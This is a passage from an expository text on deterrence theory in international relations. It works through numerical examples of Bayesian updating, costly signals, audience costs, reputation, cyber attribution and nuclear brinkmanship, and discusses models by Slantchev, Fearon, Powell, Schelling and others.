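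A game can also have several equilibria because of beliefs about moves that nobody expects. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives no answer when that evidence had been given zero probability. Slantchev allows the defender to believe anything in that case. Suppose the defender in his game starts out 95 percent sure that the challenger is hard. In one equilibrium, both types of challenger make demands, so the defender learns nothing from a demand and concedes. In another, neither type makes a demand, because the defender would take one as a sign of softness and resist. A resisted demand would give a hard challenger a payoff of −1 and a soft one −10, so both prefer the status quo.

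The belief behind the second equilibrium is strange, because a soft challenger has more to lose by making a demand. Theorists have proposed stricter rules to exclude such beliefs, but Slantchev says the question of which beliefs are reasonable is still open.

Zagare writes that equilibria in which nobody contests the status quo are rarely the only ones. He takes this as a finding about the world, that conditions favorable to peace are also consistent with war. Kim sees a loss of predictive power, because a theory that allows both outcomes can be used to explain either one afterwards, and an analyst can only guess which equilibrium occurred. Kim's objection is stronger for anyone who wants a forecast. It doesn't apply to the one-sided game, whose two equilibria never exist under the same conditions, but that game assumes the defender has no uncertainty about the challenger.

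### Deriving the probability from a voting rule

A defender may also be a group whose decision procedure is public. In *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, Aambø (2026) imagines a coalition of states that jointly own their weapons and vote on whether to retaliate. No such coalition exists. NATO's members do not own nuclear weapons collectively, and American weapons in Europe remain under American control.

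In the model, each member votes for retaliation with some probability after a real attack, and with a lower probability after a false alarm, such as an accident or an attack by somebody else. The voting rule turns these probabilities into the coalition's probability of retaliating, *R*. The challenger attacks if *R* is below *B*/(*B* + *C*), so *R* takes the place of *p*. Suppose four members have equal votes, and each is 60 percent likely to vote for retaliation after a real attack and 20 percent likely after a false alarm, the figures Aambø uses for a coalition with low resolve and poor information.

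| Votes needed | Retaliation after an attack | Retaliation after a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.002 |

The challenger in the province example, whose critical risk is 0.2, attacks a coalition that requires unanimity but not the others. The members are equally resolute in every row, so the difference in outcome comes entirely from the decision rule.

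Aambø compared seven ways of weighting the four votes across 14 sets of probabilities. On average, equal votes did best at telling real attacks from false alarms, and letting one member decide alone did worst. To choose how many votes retaliation should require, he subtracted the chance of retaliating after a false alarm from the chance of retaliating after an attack. By this measure, the best rule with equal votes usually required two votes out of four. He calls this majority rule, but two of four is half. Requiring a true majority of three would cut the chance of retaliation in the table from 0.82 to 0.48.

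His measure also leaves out the challenger's payoffs, as he acknowledges. Against a challenger with a critical risk of 0.2, requiring three votes to retaliate deters as well as requiring two, with about a sixth of the risk of retaliating by mistake. The extra credibility of requiring only two votes is useful only against a challenger whose critical risk lies between 0.48 and 0.82.

The model assumes that members vote independently and truthfully. Aambø concedes that independence is highly unlikely, since allies share intelligence and talk to each other. If the four always voted alike, the chance of retaliation would be 0.6 under every rule in the table, and even a unanimity rule would deter. The model also shows how the members' individual probabilities of voting for retaliation combine into *p*, but the challenger must judge those probabilities.

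### Must both sides start from the same beliefs?

Harsanyi's method is usually used with a *common prior*, meaning that both sides agree on the probabilities with which Nature picks the types, and any later disagreement comes from private information. In the one-sided game, the two sides could disagree about the prior without changing the result, because the challenger acts on its own prior and the defender's choice depends only on its type. The assumption matters more in two-sided games, where each state's choice depends on what it thinks the other believes.

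If two states each think they have a 70 percent chance of winning a war against the other, they cannot both be right. Under a common prior, the disagreement must come from secret information, such as a new weapon on each side. When each state sees that the other is willing to fight, it should suspect that the other has a secret too and become less confident. Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay proved in 2007 that, under that assumption, such mutual optimism cannot lead rational states into a war that either could have avoided by settling.

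Alastair Smith and Allan Stam dropped the common prior assumption in a 2004 model of war, in which two states simply disagree about how likely each is to win battles. As they fight, they see the same evidence, so their beliefs converge and they can eventually agree on a settlement. Fey and Ramsay defended the assumption in a 2006 comment on that model.

The best argument for assuming a common prior is that it constrains the analyst, who could otherwise explain any war by giving each side a sufficiently optimistic prior. The argument against it is that American and Japanese leaders, for example, never had the same information and the same beliefs at the same time. Japanese doubts in 1941 that the United States would fight to the end seem to have come from a different view of American society, and probably not from secret information.

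Assuming different priors therefore seems acceptable only where prewar documents show them, as they do for Japan. The 2007 theorem also applies only in a limited way here, because a challenger can attack a defender that would gladly have settled.

### How far do leaders follow a chain of beliefs?

A challenger has beliefs about the defender, the defender has beliefs about those beliefs, and so on without end. Harsanyi's method specifies the whole chain by assuming that everybody knows the prior and knows that everybody else knows it. Real leaders probably reason through only a few levels, and the result can depend on where they stop.

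Suppose one payoff in Slantchev's game changes, so that a hard challenger gets 1 from war instead of −1 and always makes a demand. Suppose also that the prior probability of a hard challenger is 0.5. The defender resists a demand if it is less than 80 percent sure that the challenger is hard, so a soft challenger may expect resistance and decide to keep quiet. But a defender who expects soft challengers to keep quiet will take any demand as proof of hardness and concede, so the soft challenger should make the demand. A defender who expects soft challengers to make demands, however, learns nothing from one and resists, so the soft challenger should keep quiet after all.

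In equilibrium, the soft challenger makes a demand a quarter of the time. A defender who faces a demand is then 80 percent sure that the challenger is hard, and resists half the time, which leaves the soft challenger indifferent between making a demand and not. The case for assuming an endless chain of reasoning is that no extra step can change the answer. States that face each other repeatedly might also learn to behave this way without working it out.

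A leader in a single crisis has no such practice, and may act after only one or two steps of reasoning about what the other side believes. The method can represent this with types that differ in their beliefs as well as their goals, such as a challenger that wrongly thinks the defender considers it soft. But each added type gives analysts more probabilities to estimate, and they rarely have evidence about a leader's reasoning at the third step.

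### Putting all the doubt into *p* and none into *C*

In the one-sided game, the defender's type is uncertain, but war has a single known value for the challenger. The two-sided games relax this second assumption only in part. In *Asymmetric Deterrence* (Zagare and Kilgour 1993), each player knows whether it prefers fighting to backing down but is unsure of its adversary's preference. Yet the British planners of the 1930s, who badly overestimated bomb damage, did not know how much a war would harm their own side.

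If a challenger maximizes expected utility, a model can often represent its uncertainty about the cost of punishment with a single average cost. A challenger that thinks punishment would cost it either 20 or 60, with equal probability, will behave exactly as if the cost were 40. The average must cover only the cases in which the defender does punish.

Suppose the challenger values the province at 10 and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the defender will concede it, a 40 percent chance of a short war that would leave the challenger 5 worse off, and a 10 percent chance of a long war that would leave it 200 worse off. The expected value of attacking is 5 − 2 − 20 = −17, so the challenger is deterred. If it then becomes convinced that the defender's public would tire quickly, it might cut the chance of a long war to 1 percent and raise the chance of a short one to 49 percent. The expected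 value of attacking becomes 5 − 2.45 − 2 = 0.55, and deterrence fails even though the challenger thinks the defender is as likely to fight as before (*p* is still 0.5). Insisting that it would fight would not help the defender, because the challenger's new doubt is about how long the defender would keep fighting. Jervis found roughly this mistake in American policy toward Japan.

Fixing *C* can also mislead an analyst who infers *p* from an attack. If the prize was worth 10 and the analyst assumes the challenger expected to lose 40, the analyst will infer that the challenger put *p* below 0.2, so the defender's threat seems not to have been credible. But if the challenger expected to lose only 5, it would have attacked at any *p* below 0.67. It may have thought punishment more likely than not but expected it to be mild.

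## How should threats, military moves and past conduct change that belief?

In the province example, a challenger that believes there is a 10 percent chance that the defender is hard will attack, because its critical risk is 20 percent. A hard defender would like to change the challenger's mind first. Suppose it calls up its reservists and moves troops to the border. How much this should raise the challenger's estimate depends on how often soft defenders do the same.

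In a group of 100 defenders, for example, 10 might be hard and 90 soft. If all the hard ones and 30 percent of the soft ones mobilize, the mobilizers are 10 hard and 27 soft defenders. A challenger that sees a mobilization therefore has a posterior belief of 10/37, or about 0.27, that its defender is hard. An attack is then worth 10 − 50 × 0.27 = −3.5, so the challenger holds back. If it sees no mobilization, it knows the defender is soft and attacks.

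*Bayes' rule* does this sum for any numbers. If *h* is the prior probability that the defender is hard, and hard and soft defenders mobilize with probabilities *a* and *b*, the posterior after a mobilization is

*ha* / (*ha* + (1 − *h*)*b*).

For a given prior, the challenger's updated belief depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*. A move that hard defenders make 60 percent of the time and soft ones 18 percent of the time is as informative as the mobilization above. A move that both types make equally often should leave the challenger's belief at 0.1, however menacing it looks.

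### Why soft defenders bluff some of the time

Rational defenders would not stay at 30 percent. Suppose mobilizing lowers a soft defender's payoff by 4 and a hard one's by only 1, perhaps because the soft one's public hates war and resents preparing for it. If the challenger backs off whenever it sees troops, a soft defender loses 4 by mobilizing but loses a province worth 10 to it by doing nothing, so every soft defender would want to mobilize. But if they all did, the challenger would learn nothing from a mobilization. It would go back to its prior of 0.1 and attack, and the soft defenders would have lost 4 for no benefit.

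In equilibrium, soft defenders bluff just often enough to bring the posterior down to the critical risk. This requires 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9*b*) = 0.2, so *b* is about 0.44. Of the 100 defenders, 40 soft ones and 10 hard ones mobilize. The challenger is then indifferent between attacking and holding back, and it attacks a mobilized defender 60 percent of the time. A soft defender that mobilizes expects to lose 4 + 0.6 × 10 = 10, the same as if it had done nothing, so it has no reason to bluff more or less often. A hard defender that mobilizes expects to lose 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4, which is better than the 5 it would lose by waiting for an attack and fighting.

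Slantchev calls the soft side's behavior *signal jamming*, because it blurs the inference the other side would like to draw. The signal still reduces the chance of war from 10 percent to 6 percent.

In Slantchev's *Military Threats*, defenders bluff without choosing at random, because they differ in how much they value the disputed territory. In his example, the value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A defender makes a threat if its value is above 0.5, but would fight only if it is above 0.75. A threat therefore raises the challenger's estimate of the probability that the defender would fight from 25 to 50 percent. Defenders with values between 0.5 and 0.75 are bluffing. They hope the challenger will give way, and they back down if it doesn't.

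Challengers can bluff too. When Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, the French thought resisting would probably mean war, and they let the troops stay. Slantchev writes that Hitler would not have fought.

### Free statements and sunk costs

The table repeats the calculation for different costs of mobilizing. It keeps the prior at 0.1 and assumes that mobilizing always costs a soft defender four times as much as a hard one.

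| Cost to a soft defender | Cost to a hard defender | Soft defenders that send the signal | How often the challenger attacks anyway | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | All | Always | 10% |
| 4 | 1 | 44% | 60% | 6% |
| 8 | 2 | 44% | 20% | 2% |
| 12 | 3 | None | Never | 0 |

The first row is a statement the defender loses nothing by making, such as an ambassador's private assurance that his government will fight. Soft defenders have as much reason to say this as hard ones, so the challenger learns nothing from it. Game theorists call such messages *cheap talk*.

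In the next two rows, doubling the cost does not make soft defenders bluff less, because the bluffing rate depends only on the prior and the critical risk. Instead, the challenger calls the bluff less often, since a soft defender needs a better chance of success to bluff at a cost of 8. Slantchev's lecture notes give the same surprising result. In his example, a sunk cost of 7 for the soft side cuts the rate of resistance from 50 to 15 percent and leaves the rate of bluffing unchanged. Once the cost exceeds the value of the province, as in the last row, no soft defender would accept it even if success were certain, so the signal fully reveals the defender's type.

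Cheap talk is useless only when every type of defender would like to send the same message. *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* (Trager 2013) shows that a state can make its adversary think it more willing to fight by demanding more, even though the demand carries no penalty in itself. This can happen if both sides share in the gains from avoiding a war and a high demand does not guarantee a good outcome. Such signaling does not depend on risking war and often makes it less likely. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) gives a historical reason for doubting that informative signals must always be costly. Germany conveyed its position to Russia privately and in noncommittal terms. It had no domestic audience to answer to, and could hardly have feared much for its reputation if Russia caught it bluffing. Under Bayes' rule, whether Russia should have believed the message still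 depends on how likely a Germany with other intentions would have been to send it.

### Beliefs about moves that nobody expects

The table assumes that hard defenders mobilize. If the challenger instead expects neither type of defender to mobilize, it keeps its prior of 0.1 when it sees no mobilization, and attacks. If a defender mobilizes anyway, *a* and *b* are both zero and Bayes' rule gives 0 divided by 0. The modeler then has to choose the belief, as with the unexpected demand in Slantchev's game.

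If the modeler assumes that the challenger would see mobilization as a sign of desperation, and so of softness, the challenger attacks anyway. Mobilizing then wastes money, so no defender does it, as the challenger expected. If the modeler instead assumes that the challenger would see mobilization as a sign of hardness, hard defenders will want to mobilize, and the challenger's expectation was wrong. So whether military moves can deter at all in this game may depend on what the modeler assumes the challenger would infer from a mobilization that never happens.

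In 1987 the economists In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed a rule for such cases, the *Intuitive Criterion*. The modeler asks which types could gain from the unexpected move and, if at least one could, rules out the others. If a soft defender loses 12 by mobilizing, it cannot gain even if the challenger backs off at once, because the province is worth only 10. A hard defender can gain, because it loses 3 by mobilizing but avoids a loss of 5. The challenger should therefore conclude that a defender who mobilizes is hard, which eliminates the equilibrium without mobilization. If a soft defender loses only 4 by mobilizing, both types could gain, so the criterion excludes neither and that equilibrium survives.

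The best-known result on signals between states comes from Fearon (1997), *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, which distinguishes two ways for a leader to make a signal costly. A leader can *sink costs* by paying for something in advance, such as a mobilization, or *tie hands* by creating a cost that he will suffer only if he fails to carry out the threat. In the model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal.

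With sunk costs, ruling out bluffing depends largely on the Intuitive Criterion, as Slantchev explains. When a defender can choose how much to spend, the game has many equilibria, some with bluffing. A hard defender loses 4 on average in the second row of the table, but it could spend a little more than 2.5 on a mobilization that would cost a soft defender more than 10. A challenger that follows the criterion would have to conclude that a defender who mobilizes this much is hard. The hard defender would therefore prefer this mobilization, which eliminates the bluffing equilibrium.

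The result holds only if a large enough signal exists and the defender finds it worth sending. Slantchev notes that if even the most determined defender does not value the prize highly enough, the criterion does not rule out all bluffing. The challenger must also reason about unexpected moves as the criterion assumes. Fearon himself called it a puzzle that this logic does not stop bluffing in every real case.

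### Tying hands

A leader can tie his hands by promising in public to fight. If he then backs down, voters, rivals or generals may punish him, and Fearon calls these penalties *audience costs*. A soft defender loses 10 by conceding the province and 50 by fighting. If breaking its promise would add more than 40 to its loss from conceding, it would rather fight. The promise then makes a soft defender behave like a hard one, rather than only revealing its type.

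If every challenger could be deterred, a promise that ties the defender's hands would always work, and the defender would lose nothing by making it, since it is penalized only for backing down. Suppose instead that 10 percent of challengers want the province so badly that they will attack even if they are sure of punishment, and that the defender cannot tell which ones they are. A soft defender that ties its hands then faces a 10 percent chance of a war it would hate, an expected loss of 5. It would lose 10 by conceding, so it makes the promise. All defenders make the promise, and war breaks out 10 percent of the time.

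Now suppose the only signal is the mobilization that costs a soft defender 12 and a hard one 3. Soft defenders do nothing and concede. The hard tenth of defenders mobilize and fight only the determined tenth of challengers, so the chance of war is 1 percent. Yet defenders lose about 9.4 on average, compared with about 4.6 when they tie their hands. The example illustrates Fearon's other main findings, that leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying their hands creates a greater risk of war.

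Slantchev doubts that a leader can make peace feel worse to himself than a war, with all its deaths and destruction. In 1936 the French defense minister warned that if France mobilized a million men against Hitler and then marched them home again, the government would face ridicule. Slantchev replies that ridicule is not worse than a war, so the prospect of it could not have committed France to fight. His objection is strongest for defenders as soft as the one above. But a defender that would lose 12 in a war and 10 by conceding needs audience costs of only a little over 2 to prefer fighting, and a humiliated leader could easily suffer that much.

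Audience costs can also make a threat less believable when the public punishes a leader for escalating. In the autumn of 1990, after Iraq had invaded Kuwait, President Bush doubled the American force in Saudi Arabia. Polls showed that most Americans opposed the move, and Bush tried to reassure them by offering Iraq direct talks. Saddam Hussein took the offer for a lack of resolve.

Tying one's hands can lead to war even when the adversary believes the commitment. From 1959, the Indian prime minister Nehru told his parliament that China had intruded on Indian soil and that the army was ready to drive it out. The public outcry left him unable to negotiate. The Chinese concluded that he meant it, gave up hope of a settlement, and attacked in October 1962. In the model's terms, the challenger believed Nehru's threat but was willing to fight.

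Cases like these show that audience costs exist but give little indication of how large they usually are. Their size is hard to measure because a leader who expects severe punishment for backing down will avoid bluffs that would lead to it.

### When the signal is also a weapon

In the models discussed so far, mobilizing changes only what the challenger believes. Real mobilizations also make the defender better at fighting. Slantchev (2005) argues in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that mobilizations therefore both sink costs and tie hands, and that models with only one of these effects misdescribe them.

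Military moves can have large sunk costs. After an attack on its parliament in December 2001, India moved more than half a million troops to its border with Pakistan. According to Slantchev's *Military Threats*, this cost about £1.1 billion, and some 800 soldiers died in accidents. In 1978 Argentina and Chile together spent almost $2 billion preparing for a war over the Beagle Channel that they did not fight. Pure sunk costs are harder to find, because almost anything a state buys in a crisis would help it in a war. American nuclear missiles in Western Europe may be an example. Once each superpower could destroy the other whatever happened, these missiles would not have changed the outcome of an all-out war, but paying for them may have shown that the United States cared about its allies.

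Mobilization can tie a defender's hands by reducing its losses in a war. Suppose a defender would lose 12 by fighting and 10 by conceding. If better preparation cuts its war losses to 8, it now prefers to fight, so it is committed even without an audience that would punish it for backing down. The same troops make war worse for the challenger. If they raise *C* from 40 to 50, the critical risk falls from 0.2 to about 0.17, so a lower probability that the defender will fight is enough to deter the challenger. Soft defenders can also bluff more often, mobilizing about 56 percent of the time before the posterior drops to the critical risk.

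Slantchev's own model has more moves. The defender chooses how many forces to raise. The challenger, who alone knows how much it values the territory, then either accepts the status quo or raises forces of its own. If it raises forces, the defender can give way, strike first or stand firm, and if the defender stands firm, the challenger must attack or back down. The chance of winning depends on both sides' forces and on a number for the advantage of attacking. When that number is 0.5, which favors defense, an attacker wins a third of the time against forces equal to its own and a fifth of the time against forces twice as large.

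Bluffing occurs in this model, contrary to Fearon's result. Keeping the peace can also take larger forces than fighting a war, because the defender has to raise enough to make the challenger give up. If a state raises enough forces to make itself willing to fight but too few to make its opponent back down, both sides prefer war to backing down, although each may have meant only to frighten the other.

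Fearon's comparison leaves out another advantage of sunk costs. *Signaling or Safeguarding*, a doctoral dissertation, treats mobilization as a hedge. If the signal fails and the challenger attacks, mobilization leaves the defender better prepared for the war, which a public promise would not. In the dissertation's model, such an investment can be a better signal than tying hands.

### Reputation

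A challenger can also learn from what the defender did last time. In 1982 the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson published a model of this, in which a firm fights its first competitors to scare off later ones. The province example becomes a version of this model with two changes. The defender now has two provinces and faces two challengers, one after the other, and a soft defender loses 15 in a war instead of 50, so fighting leaves it 5 worse off than conceding.

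In a single crisis a soft defender would still concede. With a second challenger watching, it may accept a loss of 5 now to save a province worth 10 later. If soft defenders always fought the first challenger, the second would learn nothing and attack. So they fight 44 percent of the time, for the same reason they mobilized at that rate above. A second challenger that has seen the defender fight then has a posterior of exactly 0.2 and attacks half the time, which keeps soft defenders indifferent between fighting and conceding.

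The first challenger faces the highest risk of a fight. It thinks 10 percent of defenders are hard and another 40 percent are soft but would fight for the sake of their reputation. Its *p* is therefore 0.5, so it holds back. That is five times the *p* of the one-shot game, which equaled the probability that the defender was hard. With two crises to come, a prior above 0.04 deters the first challenger, and with three, a prior above 0.008 does. The effect weakens toward the end, because the defender has fewer future crises in which a reputation would help. The second challenger has seen no fight, so its prior is still 0.1, and it attacks.

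Leaders often talk as if they believed something like this. President Kennedy worried that doing nothing about the Soviet missiles in Cuba, after he had publicly warned against them, would encourage the Soviet Union to move against West Berlin. In 1946 the American statesman Dean Acheson feared that failing to support Turkey would mean losing the whole Near and Middle East.

However, the model assumes that the crises are alike. Suppose instead that the first dispute is over an island worth 2 to the defender. A hard defender would lose 5 in a war, so it gives up the island, as a soft one does. Because both types concede with probability 1, Bayes' rule leaves the second challenger's belief that the defender is hard at 0.1. A challenger that took the concession as proof of softness would be mistaken and might end up in a war over the province. If half of the hard defenders would have fought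 for the island, conceding it would lower the belief only to about 0.05. The belief would fall to zero only if every hard defender would have fought.

Reputation also gives a defender less control than a public promise does. Slantchev, drawing on the political scientist Harrison Wagner, argues that a penalty for breaking a promise changes a leader's payoffs directly, whereas a loss of reputation depends on what other states infer. They may decide that the stakes were different, or that a new government has taken over. He reads historical studies by Ted Hopf, Jonathan Mercer and Daryl Press as agreeing that leaders often worry about their reputation for resolve, but finding little sign that adversaries judge them by it. If so, a state that goes to war to preserve its reputation may be fighting for something that does not exist. But the model would also predict small effects when observers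 know that past stakes were different, so the finding does not by itself show that leaders ignore past conduct.

### When the defender does not know who attacked

All these signals are meant to convince the challenger that the defender is willing to punish. Willingness is not enough if the defender cannot tell who attacked, as often happens with cyber attacks. In 1998 the United States first blamed Iraq for break-ins to military computers and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the culprits were three teenagers in California and Israel.

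Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, model a defender facing several possible attackers, at most one of which gets a chance to attack. The defender's evidence can miss an attack, falsely indicate one, or point to the wrong attacker. The defender benefits from punishing the guilty and loses by punishing the innocent, so it retaliates against a suspect only if it is sure enough that the suspect is guilty.

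A challenger in this position may be punished for an attack it did not make, so it is deterred by how much attacking raises the risk of punishment, not by the total risk. In the province example, punishment does 50 units of damage and the prize is worth 10, so the critical increase in risk is 20 percentage points. If the challenger has a 25 percent chance of punishment after attacking and a 10 percent chance after doing nothing, attacking adds only 15 points, so it attacks.

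The attackers also affect each other. If one becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after any incident and suspects the others less, so the others have less to fear and attack more. Some states take advantage of this. According to American officials, Russian military hackers disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses, when North Korea was already a natural suspect. Baliga and his coauthors conclude that a defender cannot safely handle its adversaries one at a time, or concentrate only on the worst.

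In the model, catching more attacks can backfire on the defender. Suppose, as an invented example, that Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. Each possible attacker has a chance to attack a third of the time. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75 percent sure who attacked.

At first, Iran fails to notice a third of all attacks. The Israeli attacks it notices always look Israeli, while the Saudi ones look Israeli half the time and Saudi the other half. In equilibrium, Israel takes 80 percent of its chances to attack and Saudi Arabia takes 50 percent. When an attack looks Israeli, Iran can be 76 percent sure that Israel launched it, so it retaliates. When an attack looks Saudi, Iran can be certain that Saudi Arabia launched it.

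Then Iran learns to detect Israeli attacks it used to miss, but these look Saudi. An attack that looks Saudi now has a 62 percent chance of being Israeli, so Iran is not sure enough to punish either state for it. Saudi Arabia no longer fears punishment and attacks whenever it can. More of the attacks that look Israeli may therefore be Saudi, and Iran's confidence that they are Israeli falls from 76 to 62 percent, so it stops retaliating for those too. Both states now attack at every opportunity, and the chance of an attack in any period rises from 43 to 67 percent.

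Iran's confidence started only just above the threshold, so the example shows that better detection can destroy deterrence, but not how often it would. The harm comes from detecting attacks that are hard to trace. Detecting more attacks always helps if the defender can correctly identify who launched the newly detected ones, or if its ability to tell attackers apart stays the same. Cutting false alarms also always helps.

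Stronger evidence can also weaken deterrence. Suppose that the United States retaliates with some probability when an attack seems to come from North Korean servers, although it may be a false alarm. It then discovers a snippet of code that appears in some North Korean attacks and nowhere else. When it finds the snippet, it is certain that North Korea attacked. When it doesn't, Bayes' rule implies that a false alarm is more likely than it previously thought, so it retaliates less. In Baliga and colleagues' example, North Korea responds by attacking a third of the time instead of a quarter.

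The model assumes that every piece of evidence turns up with some probability, so Bayes' rule always applies and unexpected moves cause no trouble. It has only one equilibrium because suspicion depends on how aggressive the attackers are relative to each other. But it assumes that attackers know, at least roughly, how good the defender's detection is. A defender that secretly improved its detection could only benefit.

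The model also assumes that a defender who knew the culprit would want to punish it. The defender still punishes too little, because it decides after the attack, when retaliation can no longer prevent it. If the defender could commit in advance, it would retaliate more after some kinds of evidence, and every attacker would attack less. It might retaliate less after the most ambiguous evidence, because when attacks are rarer, a faint sign of one is more likely to be a false alarm.

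## Can a threat be believed when carrying it out would be irrational?

If punishing an attack would mean nuclear war with an enemy that can strike back, there may be no hard defenders, meaning none that would rather fight than concede. A defender that would lose 10 by giving up the province and 1,000 in such a war would concede, so *p* is 0 however many missiles it owns. Mobilizing would not help either, because it deters by showing that a defender is willing to fight, and none would be.

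In his lecture on blackmail, Ellsberg listed four ways to make an irrational threat plausible. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, stake something he will lose by backing down, make the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear to be irrational. A leader can hardly stake anything whose loss would be worse than nuclear war. Theorists have therefore used chance and, more recently, emotion to explain how nuclear threats can be believed.

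### The threat that leaves something to chance

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) argued that a state can credibly threaten a risk of war even when it cannot credibly threaten war itself. An armed clash or a heightened alert can lead to a war that neither government wants, through a false alarm, a mechanical failure, a panicking officer or a misreading of the enemy's intentions. Schelling wrote that in such threats "the final decision is not altogether under the threatener's control." A challenger that is sure the defender would never choose nuclear war may still fear starting one. The challenger's *p* then measures how dangerous it thinks the confrontation is.

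One of his examples is a driver whose passenger, a hitchhiker, pulls a gun on him. The driver speeds up and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out the window. If the car were perfectly safe below sixty and certain to crash at sixty, the threat would be useless, because the hitchhiker would know the driver would never go that fast. The threat works because the danger rises gradually with speed. The driver has to share that danger until the hitchhiker gives in.

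A bigger threat is not always better, because a threat can be carried out by accident even after the other side complies. Suppose the challenger would gain 10 from an unpunished attack, and each side would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. To deter the attack, the threat must carry a risk of war above 10/1,010, or about 1 percent. Suppose also that war is a tenth as likely if the challenger complies as if it attacks. A 1 percent threat then exposes the defender to a 0.1 percent risk of war, an expected loss of 1, to protect a province worth 10. A threat of certain war would expose it to a 10 percent risk, an expected loss of 100, so the best threat is the smallest one that works, as it is in Schelling's formula.

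Schelling interpreted limited war the same way. Even if Western troops in Europe were too few to stop a Soviet invasion, fighting them would have raised the chance of a general war. He compared this to a series of trip wires, each more likely than the last to set off the explosion. Threatening a risk of war is also safer than threatening certain war if the enemy cannot be deterred. A defender that has threatened certain war must then start one or lose its credibility, while one that has threatened a one-in-twenty chance of war will probably avoid it.

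To raise the risk of all-out war, a state has to do something, such as bringing a new kind of weapon into the fighting, that leaves everyone less sure they can keep the war under control. Announcing a higher risk is not enough. Schelling pointed out that nobody would be impressed by a government that claimed to be 2 percent ready for all-out war yesterday and 7 percent ready today.

### How much risk each side will run

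Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, turns this idea into a game. Two states raise a shared risk of disaster until one backs down or the disaster happens. Each has a *risk tolerance*, which Powell calls its resolve. This is the largest risk it would run if it were sure to prevail by doing so. If prevailing is worth *w*, submitting costs *s* and disaster costs *d*, the tolerance is

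(*w* + *s*) / (*w* + *d*).

This is Ellsberg's critical risk, calculated for both sides. The challenger's is the 1 percent worked out above. Suppose the defender cares more about the province and would lose 30 by giving it up. Keeping it only preserves the status quo, so *w* is 0 and the defender's critical risk is 30/1,000, or 3 percent.

Neither side would choose a nuclear war, but the defender can hold out longer than the challenger. Holding out until the risk reaches 1 percent gives the defender an expected loss of 10, which is less than the 30 it would lose by backing down. To win, the challenger would have to hold out until the risk reached 3 percent, so its expected payoff from attacking would be 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 1,000 = −20.3. A challenger that knows this never attacks, so there is no crisis.

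In Powell's game, then, crises happen only when the states are unsure which of them has the higher tolerance for risk. He compares brinkmanship to an auction in which the highest bidder wins but every bidder pays the second-highest bid. The states bid with risk instead of money, and a state that knows it will be outbid does not bid, because the loser bears the risk too. If each state thinks it is probably the tougher one, both escalate, and each learns from the other's persistence that its opponent is tougher than it had believed.

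Even then, states usually run far less risk than they could tolerate. In one of Powell's examples, each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's tolerance is 10 percent or less. A state whose own tolerance is 10 percent gives up when the risk reaches about 2.5 percent, and because its rival often gives up sooner, it runs a risk of only about 1.5 percent. Holding out longer would make the rival more likely to quit but would not guarantee it, so the extra danger isn't worth accepting. Powell's model thus predicts the caution of real leaders, which some critics have taken as evidence against brinkmanship theory.

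If the challenger in the model builds defenses that would stop 70 percent of the defender's missiles, its expected loss in a nuclear war falls from 1,000 to 300. Its tolerance rises from 1 percent to 10/310, or about 3.2 percent, almost the same as the defender's. The challenger was sure to lose the contest without defenses, but now either side might win, so both have reason to hold out. Powell concludes that missile defenses would make the United States more willing to intervene against a small nuclear state and, unless they were extremely effective, would also make a nuclear strike on the United States more likely.

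Military power plays almost no part in this game. A later model, in Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), assumes a trade-off between military power and risk. In that model, the challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute side.

### How small risks add up

A crisis may go through many dangerous steps. If each carries a probability *h* of disaster, the chance of disaster within *n* steps is

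1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*.

If each step carries a risk *h* of 0.3 percent, three steps carry a total risk of 0.9 percent and four steps carry 1.2 percent. A challenger that would tolerate a risk of at most 1 percent, and had to commit in advance, would accept three steps but not four, even if victory were certain to follow.

Real challengers decide one step at a time, and the risks they have already survived no longer count. This challenger faces an expected loss of 0.003 × 1,000 = 3 from one more step, and it gains 10 if the defender gives way. So it takes the step whenever it thinks the defender is more than about 30 percent likely to give way next. After ten such steps, it will have run a total risk of about 3 percent, three times what it would have accepted at the outset. A challenger that lowers its estimate after each refusal, as in Powell's game, will stop, but one that always thinks the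 defender is about to give way can go on much longer.

In *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, Schram (2025) makes the nuclear risk depend on how long a conventional war lasts. In his model, wars between evenly matched armies last longer, which gives accidents more time to happen. Suppose that fighting carries a nuclear risk of 4 percent a year. With one setting of his formula, a war between equal armies lasts about three months on average and carries a total nuclear risk of 1 percent. A war that one side is 90 percent likely to win lasts about a month and carries a risk of 0.4 percent.

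A state that fears nuclear accidents therefore has a reason to win quickly with overwhelming force. Schram suggests this helps explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian Revolution of 1956 so decisively, although earlier theories would have predicted restraint.

He also finds that the risk of accidents can weaken a defender's threat. Suppose that, without nuclear weapons, a defender would be 5 units better off fighting for an ally than abandoning it. If nuclear weapons add a 1 percent risk of losing 1,000 units in a fight, that risk lowers the expected value of fighting by 10, so the defender would now rather abandon the ally. To make its threat credible again, it may need a larger army than it would have needed without nuclear weapons.

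### Putting numbers on the Cuban missile crisis

*We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) models the Cuban missile crisis as a game of chicken played once a day for up to thirteen days. Each day, both sides choose whether to concede or defy. If both defy, a nuclear disaster happens with a probability that rises as the crisis goes on, and if they escape it, they play again the next day. Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth −1. Each side's loss from a disaster is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and only that side knows its own loss. A side that would lose less than 1 in a disaster never concedes, and each side has a 10 percent chance of being this type.

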